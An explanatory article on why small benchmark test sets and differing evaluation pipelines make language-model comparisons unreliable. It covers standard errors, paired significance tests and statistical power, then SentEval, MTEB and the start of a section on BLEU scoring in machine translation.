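# Why small benchmark datasets make model comparisons unreliable, and what shared evaluation pipelines do about it

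## How test-set size and evaluation settings affect a score

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue or answer a text. Researchers compare models by giving each one the same fixed set of test items, which may be questions, sentences or tasks, and marking the results. The set and its marking rules make up a benchmark, and a model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Developers publish accuracies when they release a model, and other people use them to decide which model is better.

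Benchmarks vary widely in size. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, has about 14,000 test items, while HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, has 164. Hard benchmarks tend to be small because paying experts to write and check the questions is expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a benchmark on legal contracts whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million.

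Suppose one research group reports that model A scores 80.0 percent on a 500-item benchmark, and another reports 81.0 percent for model B. The gap is five items. Whether it justifies ranking B above A, as most readers and leaderboard maintainers would, depends on how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Published scores rarely come with that information. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, criticizes the field for mostly treating scores as exact measurements and leaving off error bars.

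### What two research groups can do differently

Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings the model does not learn, such as how fast it learns. They use the test set only at the end, because a group that tries twenty settings on it and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck on those particular items.

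Suppose both groups respect that rule and use the same test set. They still have to get from a model to a number, and everything on that path is the evaluation pipeline. They can part ways at any of these stages:

- preprocessing, meaning changes to the text before the model or the scoring program receives it, such as lowercasing or splitting into tokens
- the prompt that wraps each question or, for models that output only numerical representations of text, the classifier that the experimenter trains on top
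- decoding, which includes the sampling temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each next word), the length limit and the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run
- the scaffold, if the model works as an agent: the program around it that supplies tools, memory and stopping rules, and the computing environment it runs in
- the extraction of a final answer from the model's output
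- the metric, and the second model that does the grading if there is one
- the company and software through which the group gets access to the model

A configuration is one particular setting of all these choices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reruns benchmarks independently, shows in *Why benchmarking is hard* that configurations differ even for a simple benchmark. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 science questions with four options each, so the prompt and the sampling settings are almost the only choices. Four public code libraries each use a different prompt for it, and only two of the prompts tell the model to think step by step. The libraries' default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

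When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much across repeated runs of the same implementation.

### The standard error of an accuracy

How can six points mean nothing? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the assumption that the items on a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. The quantity of interest is the accuracy p that the model would have over that whole population. On each drawn item the model scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a variable of that kind has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between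 the measured accuracy and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.8, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points for 30 items, 1.8 points for 500 and 0.34 points for 14,000. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the interval for model A's 80.0 percent on 500 items runs from 76.5 to 83.5 percent, and model B's 81.0 percent is well inside it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items because it shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

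Sampling error comes from the choice of test questions, not from randomness in the model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, each model's total would vary from one set of 100 questions to another, with a standard deviation of about five, so a lead of two is too small to show which model is better.

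B did answer more of these 500 items correctly, but that doesn't establish that it would do better on similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of questions like them. In its data on current models, some pairs differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reader who wants to know which model is better at mathematics or law needs generalized accuracy.

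The formula is least reliable on small test sets. If a model gets all 30 items right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the error bar wrongly shrinks to nothing. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. For 30 right out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89 to 100 percent.

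The simple formula for standard error assumes that test items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Miller computed a standard error that accounted for this grouping and got 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

### Random flips and systematic shifts

If a group changes part of the evaluation configuration, such as the wording of the prompt, and reruns the same model on the same items, some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

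Suppose each item's result flips with probability f, equally often in each direction. Each item then changes the number of right answers by +1 or −1, with probability f/2 each, or leaves it unchanged. This change has mean zero and variance f, so over n independent items the score moves by about √(f/n). For f = 0.1, the table compares this movement with the standard error and with a different kind of change, which lowers the model's score by 2 points on average regardless of test size. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

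| Test items | Standard error at 80 percent accuracy | Typical movement from random flips | Systematic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 2 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 14,000 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 2 |

Flips between right and wrong answers can roughly balance out, even though a model at 80 percent accuracy has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct, so a random disturbance would be expected to lower its score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied models compressed by storing their numbers with less precision. Across six compression methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by 0 to 2 percent, while up to 13.6 percent of the items flipped, in roughly equal numbers each way. Their explanation is that when a model is wrong, its first choice usually beats its second by a smaller margin, so a small disturbance is more likely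 to change the answer. In one large model, 4-bit compression changed 5.0 percent of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

Compression changes the model rather than the pipeline, but much smaller changes also flip answers. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that converting image-recognition models to run on devices flipped 2.4 to 4.1 percent of decisions even when accuracy was preserved. Two conversions that differed only in the 256 inputs used for calibration disagreed about as often. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes flips caused by a different inference engine, a restart or a change in how the software batches its inputs. An f of 0.1 is therefore illustrative, and a real configuration change may produce a lower or much higher value.

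The last column of the table behaves differently because it reflects a systematic shift rather than random variation. If an answer-extraction rule accepts "(B)" but rejects "B.", a model that writes "B." one time in fifty when it is right loses about 2 percent of its correct answers on a test of any size. Nobody would notice the loss on 30 items, but on 14,000 it is several times the random variation, and the narrow error bar makes the wrong score look trustworthy. Small test sets amplify the effect of random flips and hide systematic shifts, but using a larger test set does not remove the shift.

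Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows by simulation that an error bar based only on variation between items contains the true value less often as the number of items grows. In a safety benchmark where other models grade the answers, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent. Adding items to that benchmark would mostly waste money. Moving from one grader and one prompt to three of each cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Averaging over configurations reduces the error because each configuration shifts the score differently, and some of the shifts cancel.

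In 2024 Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65 percent on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55 percent, give or take 3, averaged over 16 runs. Both used the same questions, so luck in the choice of items cannot explain the gap. Random variation between runs is also an unlikely explanation. Even if a third of the items flipped between right and wrong from one run to the next, the typical difference between runs, √(f/n), would be only about 4 points. That leaves a difference in evaluation settings, which Epoch AI also believes is the cause, though it could not identify the specific difference because evaluators often do not report the prompt and temperature. Such gaps seem to be the exception, since Epoch AI later found that most developers' own scores on the benchmark agree closely with its reruns.

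### Comparing two models item by item

If A and B answered the same items, throwing both sets of answers into two separate averages wastes information. An easy test makes both models look good, and the luck of having drawn easy items largely cancels when one subtracts. A paired comparison exploits this. It needs only a two-by-two table of results. Here are invented counts for 500 items on which A scores 80 percent and B scores 84:

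| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 20 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

The 440 items on which the models agree cannot help to separate them. What remains is 60 disagreements, 40 in B's favour and 20 in A's. If the models were equally good, the disagreements would split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is. With b items that only A gets right and c items that only B gets right, the statistic is

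(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and if it exceeds 3.84 the difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level, meaning that equally good models would produce so uneven a split less than one time in twenty. Here it is 19²/60, or 6.0, so B's lead counts. An unpaired comparison of 80 and 84 percent would have missed it, because the standard error of the difference between two separate averages of this kind is 2.4 points and the lead is only 1.65 times that. Had the same four-point lead come from 70 disagreements won and 50 lost, the statistic would have been 3.0 and the lead would not have counted.

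This is the same as the flip calculation. Without the small correction of 1, the statistic is (score gap / √(f/n))², where f is the share of items on which the models disagree. The test can therefore compare two models in one configuration or one model in two configurations. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it both to compare models and to compare two methods of scoring the same model.

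The 80.0 and 81.0 percent scores in the two papers differ by five items out of 500. For that gap, the test statistic is largest when the models disagree on exactly five items and B gets all five right, which gives 4²/5, or 3.2. This is too low to be significant, so no pattern of answers can make a one-point lead on 500 items significant by this test. The smallest lead that can be significant is six items, with all the disagreements in the same direction. On a 30-item benchmark, six items are 20 points.

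McNemar's test has long been the standard advice. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, compared five tests and concluded that McNemar's is the only one with an acceptable rate of false alarms when a learning algorithm can be run only once. Dietterich also noted that the test takes the two trained models as given, so it doesn't show whether A would have beaten B with another random seed or other training data. The test also can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a more favourable configuration. If B was evaluated with a prompt that happened to suit it, the test will find a significant difference that is real but partly due to the prompt.

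### What a small test can detect, and why it exaggerates

A non-significant result does not show that two models are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. The power of a test is the probability that it yields a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that reaches this power. For reasonably large samples, it is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. An observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for four out of five results to reach that threshold.

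Applying this requires the standard error of a paired difference, which depends on how often the models disagree. Wang measured it for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks it is close to the standard error of a single model's score. Using that approximation, the minimum detectable effect at 80 percent accuracy is about 5 points on 500 items and just under 1 point on 14,000. The approximation is unreliable on 30 items, but by an exact calculation, even a perfect model would come out significantly better than a model with 80 percent accuracy only 57 percent of the time.

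Miller also calculated that detecting a true difference of 3 points takes about 969 independent questions, under somewhat more favourable assumptions about how strongly the models' scores are correlated. A new benchmark should therefore have at least 1,000. Many benchmarks in use have far fewer. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that several popular test sets were too small to reliably detect improvements of the size researchers typically claimed. Averaging repeated runs of each model helps when much of the noise comes from the model's own sampling.

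When a test has low power, the significant results it produces also tend to exaggerate the true difference. Card and colleagues imagine two dialogue systems, where 65 percent of all people prefer system B. A poll of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80 percent of the time, and a poll of 25 people about 30 percent of the time. For the smaller poll to reach significance in B's favor, at least 18 of the 25 people, or 72 percent, must choose B, so every such result overstates the true preference. With 100 people the threshold is 61 percent, so a poll that finds the true 65 percent is significant.

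*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. The ratio is a harmless 1.12 at 80 percent power but becomes a problem below 50 percent. If the true effect equals one standard error, power is 17 percent and the ratio is about 2.5. On a 500-item benchmark, this would happen if a model's true advantage were 1.8 points. Five out of six comparisons would find no significant difference. The sixth would show a lead averaging about 4.5 points, and researchers are most likely to publish that result. A later group that reruns the comparison and measures the true 1.8-point advantage will then appear to have failed to replicate the work.

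The effect appears in real data, most clearly in fields with very small samples. In *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, a study of brain recordings, average power with 30 participants was about 10 percent, and 98.6 percent of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the exaggeration ratio helps neither to design a study nor to interpret one, and that researchers would do better to test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size worth caring about. That is sensible advice for benchmarks, where a true difference of exactly zero between two models is implausible. But small test sets remain a problem, because showing that B beats A by at least one point takes more items than showing that B beats A at all.

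## Sentence embeddings and the SentEval toolkit

Some language models turn a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a sentence embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. Search engines compare the embedding of a query with the embeddings of documents, and programmers with few labelled examples train small classifiers on embeddings instead of raw text. The simplest way to make an embedding is to look up a ready-made vector for each word and average them. With GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from 2014, this gives 300 numbers. InferSent and SkipThought, two of the best-known encoders around 2018, passed the words through a trained neural network and output 4,096 and 4,800 numbers respectively.

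A sentence embedding is a list of numbers with no accuracy of its own, so researchers tested embeddings through classification tasks. They kept the encoder fixed, embedded every sentence in a labelled dataset and trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings. One commonly used dataset was TREC, which labels questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a location or a number. A high score suggests that the embeddings hold the information the task needs, but the score also depends on the classifier and the text preparation.

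Conneau and Kiela (2018), in *SentEval*, complained that every group had its own evaluation pipeline, with different preprocessing, evaluation architectures (the classifier on top) and hyperparameters. Because the datasets were often small, they wrote, minor differences in setup could lead to very different outcomes, and results from different papers were not fully comparable. They called the problem well known but ran no experiment to measure it, such as putting one encoder through several groups' pipelines. Later researchers did measure effects of this kind, and their results support the complaint. But several of the largest effects were systematic shifts, which would have appeared on a dataset of any size.

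### How SentEval turns an embedding into a score

SentEval is a toolkit that runs any encoder through one set of tasks and one pipeline:

1. A script downloads the datasets, splits the text into tokens with the Moses tokenizer, a standard program from machine translation research, and saves everything in the same character encoding.
2. The user writes two functions. The optional `prepare` sees the whole dataset once and can, for example, build a table of word vectors. `batcher` receives a few sentences at a time and returns their embeddings.
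3. The toolkit trains a classifier on the embeddings. This is either logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each label, or a network with one hidden layer. For some tasks on sentence pairs, the classifier receives both embeddings along with their difference and their product, number by number.
4. The optimizer settings for logistic regression are fixed: the Adam algorithm, batches of 64, a validation check after every four passes through the data, and a stop after five checks without improvement.
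5. The toolkit tunes the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, by trying several values on validation data.
6. Four of the datasets have no official test set, so the toolkit uses 10-fold cross-validation. It cuts the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth and rotates until every sentence has served as a test item once. A second cross-validation inside each training portion chooses the penalty. TREC has its own test set, so there cross-validation only chooses the penalty.

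The toolkit also offers faster optimizer settings for prototyping, with a warning that the results will be slightly worse, and users can customize the classifier. Knowing that a study used SentEval is therefore not quite enough to identify its configuration.

The table gives the sizes of nine of the datasets, including training data, along with some of the baseline accuracies Conneau and Kiela published. The toolkit also has two much larger datasets of about 560,000 items each.

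| Dataset | Size | GloVe, logistic regression | GloVe, hidden layer | SkipThought | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | 4,000 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 86.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 5,700 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 76.2 |
| TREC (question types) | 6,000 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| SICK-E (entailment) | 10,000 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 86.3 |
| SUBJ (subjectivity) | 10,000 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
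| MR (movie reviews) | 11,000 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| MPQA (opinion polarity) | 11,000 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, 5 labels) | 12,000 | 44.7 | 45.4 | – | 46.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 labels) | 70,000 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 84.6 |

Replacing logistic regression with the hidden-layer network, while keeping the embeddings fixed, raises GloVe's score on TREC from 83.0 to 85.2. This 2.2-point gain is larger than the 0.2-point gap between SkipThought and InferSent on the same dataset.

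The TREC dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists 5,452 training questions and 500 test questions. *Bidirectional Tree-Structured LSTM with Head Lexicalization* (2016) gives the same split and holds out 500 randomly chosen training questions because TREC has no validation set. With 500 test questions, 0.2 points is a single question, so the table gives no reason to rank SkipThought above InferSent on this task. The 2.2 points from the change of classifier are 11 questions, a difference that is significant by McNemar's test only if the two classifiers disagreed on at most 25 questions. The paper gives no item-level results, so readers can't check this from the table.

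Researchers still report differences as small as one test question. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Variational Quantum Circuit Approach* (2026) compares two models on a subset of TREC with 44 test questions, and their scores differ by one question, or 2.27 points. The researchers state that this doesn't establish an improvement. They didn't save the models' answers to individual questions, so a paired comparison isn't possible.

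Conneau and Kiela saw no improvement from the hidden layer for encoders with very large embeddings, such as InferSent and SkipThought. Adding it therefore shrinks GloVe's deficit to SkipThought on SST-2 from 2.6 points to 0.6, although neither encoder has changed. Using logistic regression for every encoder makes the scores comparable, but it still favours some encoders over others.

### Large embeddings and simple classifiers

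Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) object in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* that a fixed logistic regression favours large embeddings. The classifier has one weight for each embedding dimension and label, so with TREC's six labels it has 1,800 weights for averaged GloVe vectors and about 24,600 for InferSent. A flat boundary is also more likely to separate two groups of points when the points have more dimensions. When the researchers trained larger word vectors and averaged them, scores rose with size. At equal size, some well-regarded encoders had little or no advantage over the averages.

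In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested encoders that had learned nothing about sentences. They either multiplied GloVe vectors by a random matrix or passed them through networks with random weights, producing 4,096-dimensional sentence embeddings in each case. They kept SentEval's default settings and averaged the results over five random seeds. On TREC, the ordinary GloVe average scored 81.5 and the random matrix scored 88.8, slightly above the published scores of both SkipThought and InferSent. None of the 7.3-point gain came from learning how words combine.

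On average over ten tasks, the best random encoder scored 0.4 points higher than SkipThought, which took about a month to train, and 1.7 points lower than a version of InferSent that Wieting and Kiela trained themselves. The comparison is slightly unfair to SkipThought, which used older word vectors. With 24,576 dimensions, the best random encoder scored 92.2 on TREC. For the three random encoders with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation across random seeds on TREC was 0.3 to 1.1 points, which is larger than the gap between SkipThought and InferSent in the SentEval table.

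The argument for keeping logistic regression is that a weak classifier can't make up for a poor encoder. With a deep network on top, a good score may only show that the network was good. A simple classifier also takes little compute and has few settings to tune. Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2022) give much the same reason for SentEval's simple classifiers in *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations*. Their Spanish version keeps the optimizer and batch size but replaces the Moses tokenizer with spaCy.

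Eger and colleagues answer that people who use embeddings in practice would probably put a stronger classifier on top, so the test measures a situation few of them will be in. They worry more that the ranking of encoders might depend on the classifier. They knew of only one paper with evidence on this, in which the hidden-layer network added 3.4 points for the encoder that paper introduced and 2.2 for InferSent. The InferSent gain seems at odds with the SentEval paper, where InferSent gained nothing from the same kind of change.

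They recommend comparing embeddings of the same size and reporting results for at least the two classifiers. The first recommendation is right for a researcher who wants to know whether training an encoder accomplished anything. It matters less to someone choosing an encoder to use, who can take the larger embedding if they have enough memory.

### Shifts that more data would not remove

SentEval also includes similarity tests that use no classifier. For these tests, people have rated how close two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. The toolkit computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which depends on the angle between them, and then correlates these values with the human ratings. Without a classifier or hyperparameters, the procedure would seem to have little that could vary.

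Eger and colleagues changed only how the embeddings were normalized before computing the cosines. They shifted and rescaled each position to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset, then scaled every embedding to length 1. Without this normalization, a position with a large value in every sentence dominates the cosine and makes all sentences look alike. Normalizing raised the correlation for averaged GloVe vectors from 0.41 to 0.62. The gap between the best and worst of nine encoders shrank from 29 points (0.41 to 0.70) to 9 points (0.62 to 0.71).

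The best encoder also changed, from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which stayed at 0.70, to Sent2Vec, which rose from 0.67 to 0.71. A lead of 0.01 without an error bar is weak evidence that Sent2Vec is better. The shrinking range is much more convincing, since it means that most of the apparent advantage of sophisticated encoders over averaged GloVe vectors disappeared after a rescaling that any trained classifier could easily have learned. In the tests with classifiers, normalization had smaller effects but still changed some ranks, so Eger and colleagues suggest tuning it as a hyperparameter for each encoder and task.

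SentEval's own code also shifted scores. Before embedding a dataset, the toolkit sorts the sentences by length and groups them into batches. Neural-network software then pads the shorter sentences in each batch with zeros to equal length. For each position in the embedding, the original InferSent took the largest value across the words and the padding. If the largest value from the words was negative, the padding replaced it with zero. A sentence's embedding therefore depended on which other sentences were in its batch.

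A classifier could use the zeros from the padding as a clue to the answer, because most of the affected sentences were positive. Wieting and Kiela found that the padding affected 23 percent of the sentences in the movie reviews, and 91 percent of those were positive. In the product reviews it affected 59 percent, of which 82 percent were positive. The table compares accuracies with and without the sorting, with the padding included in both cases. GenSen, another trained encoder, handled padding the way InferSent did.

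| Encoder | Movie reviews, sorted | Movie reviews, unsorted | Product reviews, sorted | Product reviews, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 81.7 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| InferSent | 81.6 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| GenSen | 82.7 | 78.1 | 87.4 | 84.2 |

A network with random weights matched InferSent on movie reviews when sorting was used, but InferSent was 2.7 points better without it. The dataset has 11,000 sentences, all used as test items, so sampling error can't explain a change this large. Because the sorting was part of the shared toolkit, other groups that reran these encoders through SentEval would have reproduced the inflated scores and taken the agreement as confirmation.

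### Cross-validation as a remedy for small test sets

Cross-validation is the part of SentEval that deals directly with small datasets. If the toolkit set aside a tenth of the 4,000 product reviews as a test set, an accuracy of 80 percent would have a standard error of 2.0 points. Instead, it tests on each tenth in turn, so every review is used for testing and the standard error falls to roughly 0.6 points.

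The usual view is that repeating cross-validation with new random splits adds little once every item has been in a test set. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. They drew small datasets from very large ones, repeatedly split each into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, and used hundreds of thousands of leftover items to measure how good each trained model really was. They report a "sample gain", which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give a score as precise as the one from repeated splits.

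On a dataset of restaurant and business reviews, with 1,000 items for training and 250 for testing, 20 splits gave these gains for three language models:

| Model | Sample gain | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.4 | 5.2 to 11.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 11.1 | 7.9 to 16.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.1 | 4.3 to 9.8 |

For BERT, 250 test items were therefore equivalent to about 1,850. For ridge regression, a simple linear method, the gain on simulated data was 4.1 after 20 splits and only 4.8 after 200.

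The difference between BERT and ridge regression follows from an approximate formula. With K splits,

sample gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

where ω is the share of the data used for testing, multiplied by the correlation between the errors that two of the trained models make on the same items. Suppose training on a different 80 percent of the data always gives a model with the same errors. The correlation is then 1 and ω is 0.2. Twenty splits give a gain of 4.2, and no number of splits can take it past 5, which is what one would get by testing on the whole dataset once. Ridge regression behaves almost exactly like this. Neural networks come out somewhat different each time, so some of their errors are accidents of one training run, and averaging over many runs removes those as well. At ω = 0.1 the gain from 20 splits is 6.9. SentEval's logistic regression is a penalized linear method like ridge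 regression, so it probably has little to gain from extra splits.

Many researchers keep one split and retrain with different random seeds, which takes less work than using new splits. In a simulation with a small neural network and 100 training items, 20 retrainings on a fixed split gave a gain of 2.1, compared with 6.7 for 20 new splits. For ridge regression, which has no randomness, retraining gave no gain. New seeds average out the variation between training runs, but the test items stay the same, so the result still depends on the luck of which items were chosen.

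A precise score for each model still doesn't show which is better. Eve and colleagues found that when two models really differ, repeated splitting ranks them correctly more often than a single split does. But a significance test within one cross-validation run detected these differences far less often, and more splits did not help. The splits share data, so their scores are not independent, and no formula based on the errors from a single run gives an unbiased error bar for every kind of data.

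With 3,000 training items, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on roughly 70 to 85 percent of single splits, but BERT had the slightly higher average because XLM-RoBERTa's training occasionally failed badly. Which model is better depends on whether the user can detect a failed run and start again.

Cross-validation is also useful only when there is a training step to repeat. Someone testing a finished chatbot on 198 science questions already uses all of them, so splitting them would achieve nothing. Cross-validation doesn't remove a systematic shift in scores either. The inflated movie review scores came from a pipeline that used it.

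### From SentEval to the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark

Four years after SentEval, Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) made nearly the same complaint in *MTEB*, that preprocessing and hyperparameters may influence results, so it was unclear whether an improvement came only from a favourable pipeline. SentEval had not solved the problem, partly because it covered too little. It lacked search and clustering tasks, in which programs compare embeddings directly, and it predated the transformer networks that most newer encoders used. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the last change to SentEval's code was in March 2024.

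The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) began with 58 datasets in 112 languages and eight types of task. Its classification tasks still used logistic regression, now with at most 100 training iterations, so the objection about embedding size still applies to them. Most of the other types don't train a classifier. In retrieval, for example, the software ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's.

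The wider range of tasks immediately showed that a model could do well on similarity and poorly on retrieval. SimCSE, an encoder its developers had evaluated on similarity and classification, averaged 79.1 on the similarity datasets, not far from the best score of 82.6. On retrieval it scored 21.8, about the same as averaged GloVe vectors at 21.6, while the best model scored 50.3. None of the 33 models was best on every task.

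Using dozens of datasets also reduces the effect of chance results on any single one, but a model's overall score then depends on how the datasets are averaged. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes two averages for the current English version of MTEB, which has 41 datasets in seven task types. One is taken over all datasets, and the other first averages within each task type. The choice can change which model ranks higher. In the 2022 results, SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, a model trained for search, scores 58.8 and the much smaller MPNet scores 57.8 when every dataset counts equally. When every task type counts equally, the same results give MPNet 57.5 and SGPT 57.2. SGPT is strongest in retrieval, which has 15 of the 56 English datasets in that version and therefore has more weight in the first average.

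### Keeping MTEB's results reproducible

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Maintaining MTEB* how to keep a benchmark like this usable. They version the tasks, datasets, models and code, and record which versions produced each result. Clustering and classifier training depend on random starting points, so MTEB fixes the random seeds. This makes reruns match, but everyone gets the same random draw and nobody sees how much another seed would have changed the score.

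The leaderboard used to collect scores that developers reported on their own model pages. It now takes them from a public repository, where maintainers and other users can review each submission. During the switch, the maintainers had trouble reproducing many of the reported scores, usually because the model needed some special treatment:

- The E5 models expect the word "query:" or "passage:" in front of each text.
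- Nomic's models use different prompts for different types of task.
- NV-Embed adds a prompt to queries only, while E5-Mistral adds one to both queries and documents.
- Some models do not scale their embeddings to length 1.

The BGE models scored well below their published results until MTEB added support for the prefixes they were trained to expect. Adding this support departed from SentEval's plan to use identical settings for every model. But leaving out a prefix that a model was trained with is an evaluation error, so part of the configuration has to come with the model.

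Versioning has also caused problems. Chung and colleagues admit that they sometimes released changes that broke compatibility under version numbers meant for compatible releases, which frustrated regular users. They also have to trust that companies keep serving the same version of any model available only through the company's interface.

MTEB's maintainers also had to deal with developers who train on the benchmark's own training data. MTEB now computes a zero-shot score, which is the fraction of benchmark datasets the model did not train on. At first the leaderboard showed only models with a perfect zero-shot score or with unknown training data. This penalized developers for disclosing that they had trained on benchmark data, so after complaints the maintainers removed the filter and displayed the score instead. On the older English version of the benchmark, the highest-ranking models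 had trained on benchmark tasks.

### MTEB in 2026

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes MTEB as now the standard leaderboard for text embeddings. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese counterpart, ranks 93 models on 22 tasks and adds bootstrap intervals, which show how much the ranking depends on which tasks are included. The models fall into roughly a dozen tiers. The leader, Google's gemini-embedding-001, is distinguishable from all but five of the other 92 models. The suite can therefore be used to separate good models from mediocre ones, but not to identify the best one, which is what most people consult a leaderboard for.

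Close scores at the top can also hide real differences. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compares models on original datasets and on altered versions of them. Four of the models scored between 90.9 and 92.4 on the original Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank. On the altered version, they scored between 79.6 and 87.6 and ranked in a different order, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 over three runs.

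Model-specific settings have become another problem. Many current embedding models take a short instruction along with the text, and MTEB tests each model with one instruction per task, which the model's developer may choose. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) used other language models to help write about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 datasets, then ran six embedding models on all of them. The standard deviation of a model's scores on a task was typically 2 to 6 percent of its average, but reached 30 to 45 percent for some model-task pairs. Most models' official scores were above the median score from the alternative instructions, but a few were far below it, including those of the BGE models on several tasks.

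Giving one model its best instructions while the others kept their defaults changed the ranking, moving bge-large from fifth to third of six. When the others got their worst instructions instead, every model could come first, even the one that had been last. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present the second case as an upper limit, since no contributor to the leaderboard controls a competitor's instructions. The first case can happen without bad intent if a developer tries several instructions and reports the one that worked best. All six models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected by the choice of instructions.

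MTEB has since made such choices easier to trace. *MVEB* (2026), which extends the benchmark to video, reports that the software now saves the full settings of a run with every result file and keeps non-standard experiments separate from a model's official results. Readers can see which settings produced a score, but they still have to rerun the model to find out how it would score with a different instruction. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, the latter also an MTEB maintainer, want benchmarks to test several instructions and publish the spread of scores.

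## Machine translation: tokenization, BLEU scores and SacreBLEU

In machine translation, a system's score can change even when its output stays the same. Researchers run the system on a test set, often of a few thousand sentences, and compare its output with reference translations written by people. For two decades, nearly all of them have used BLEU, a metric that counts the short word sequences the two texts share. The count depends on where one word ends and the next begins, and research groups drew those boundaries differently.

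### How BLEU works

The scoring program splits both texts into tokens, which are words and punctuation marks, and lists every run of one, two, three and four consecutive tokens in the system's output. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of those runs that also occur in the reference. A run that the system repeats counts at most as often as the reference contains it. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a paper on a multilingual translation benchmark, gives the usual formula:

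BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄))

The exponential part is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output has at least as many tokens as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the output. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was sure of. Papers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

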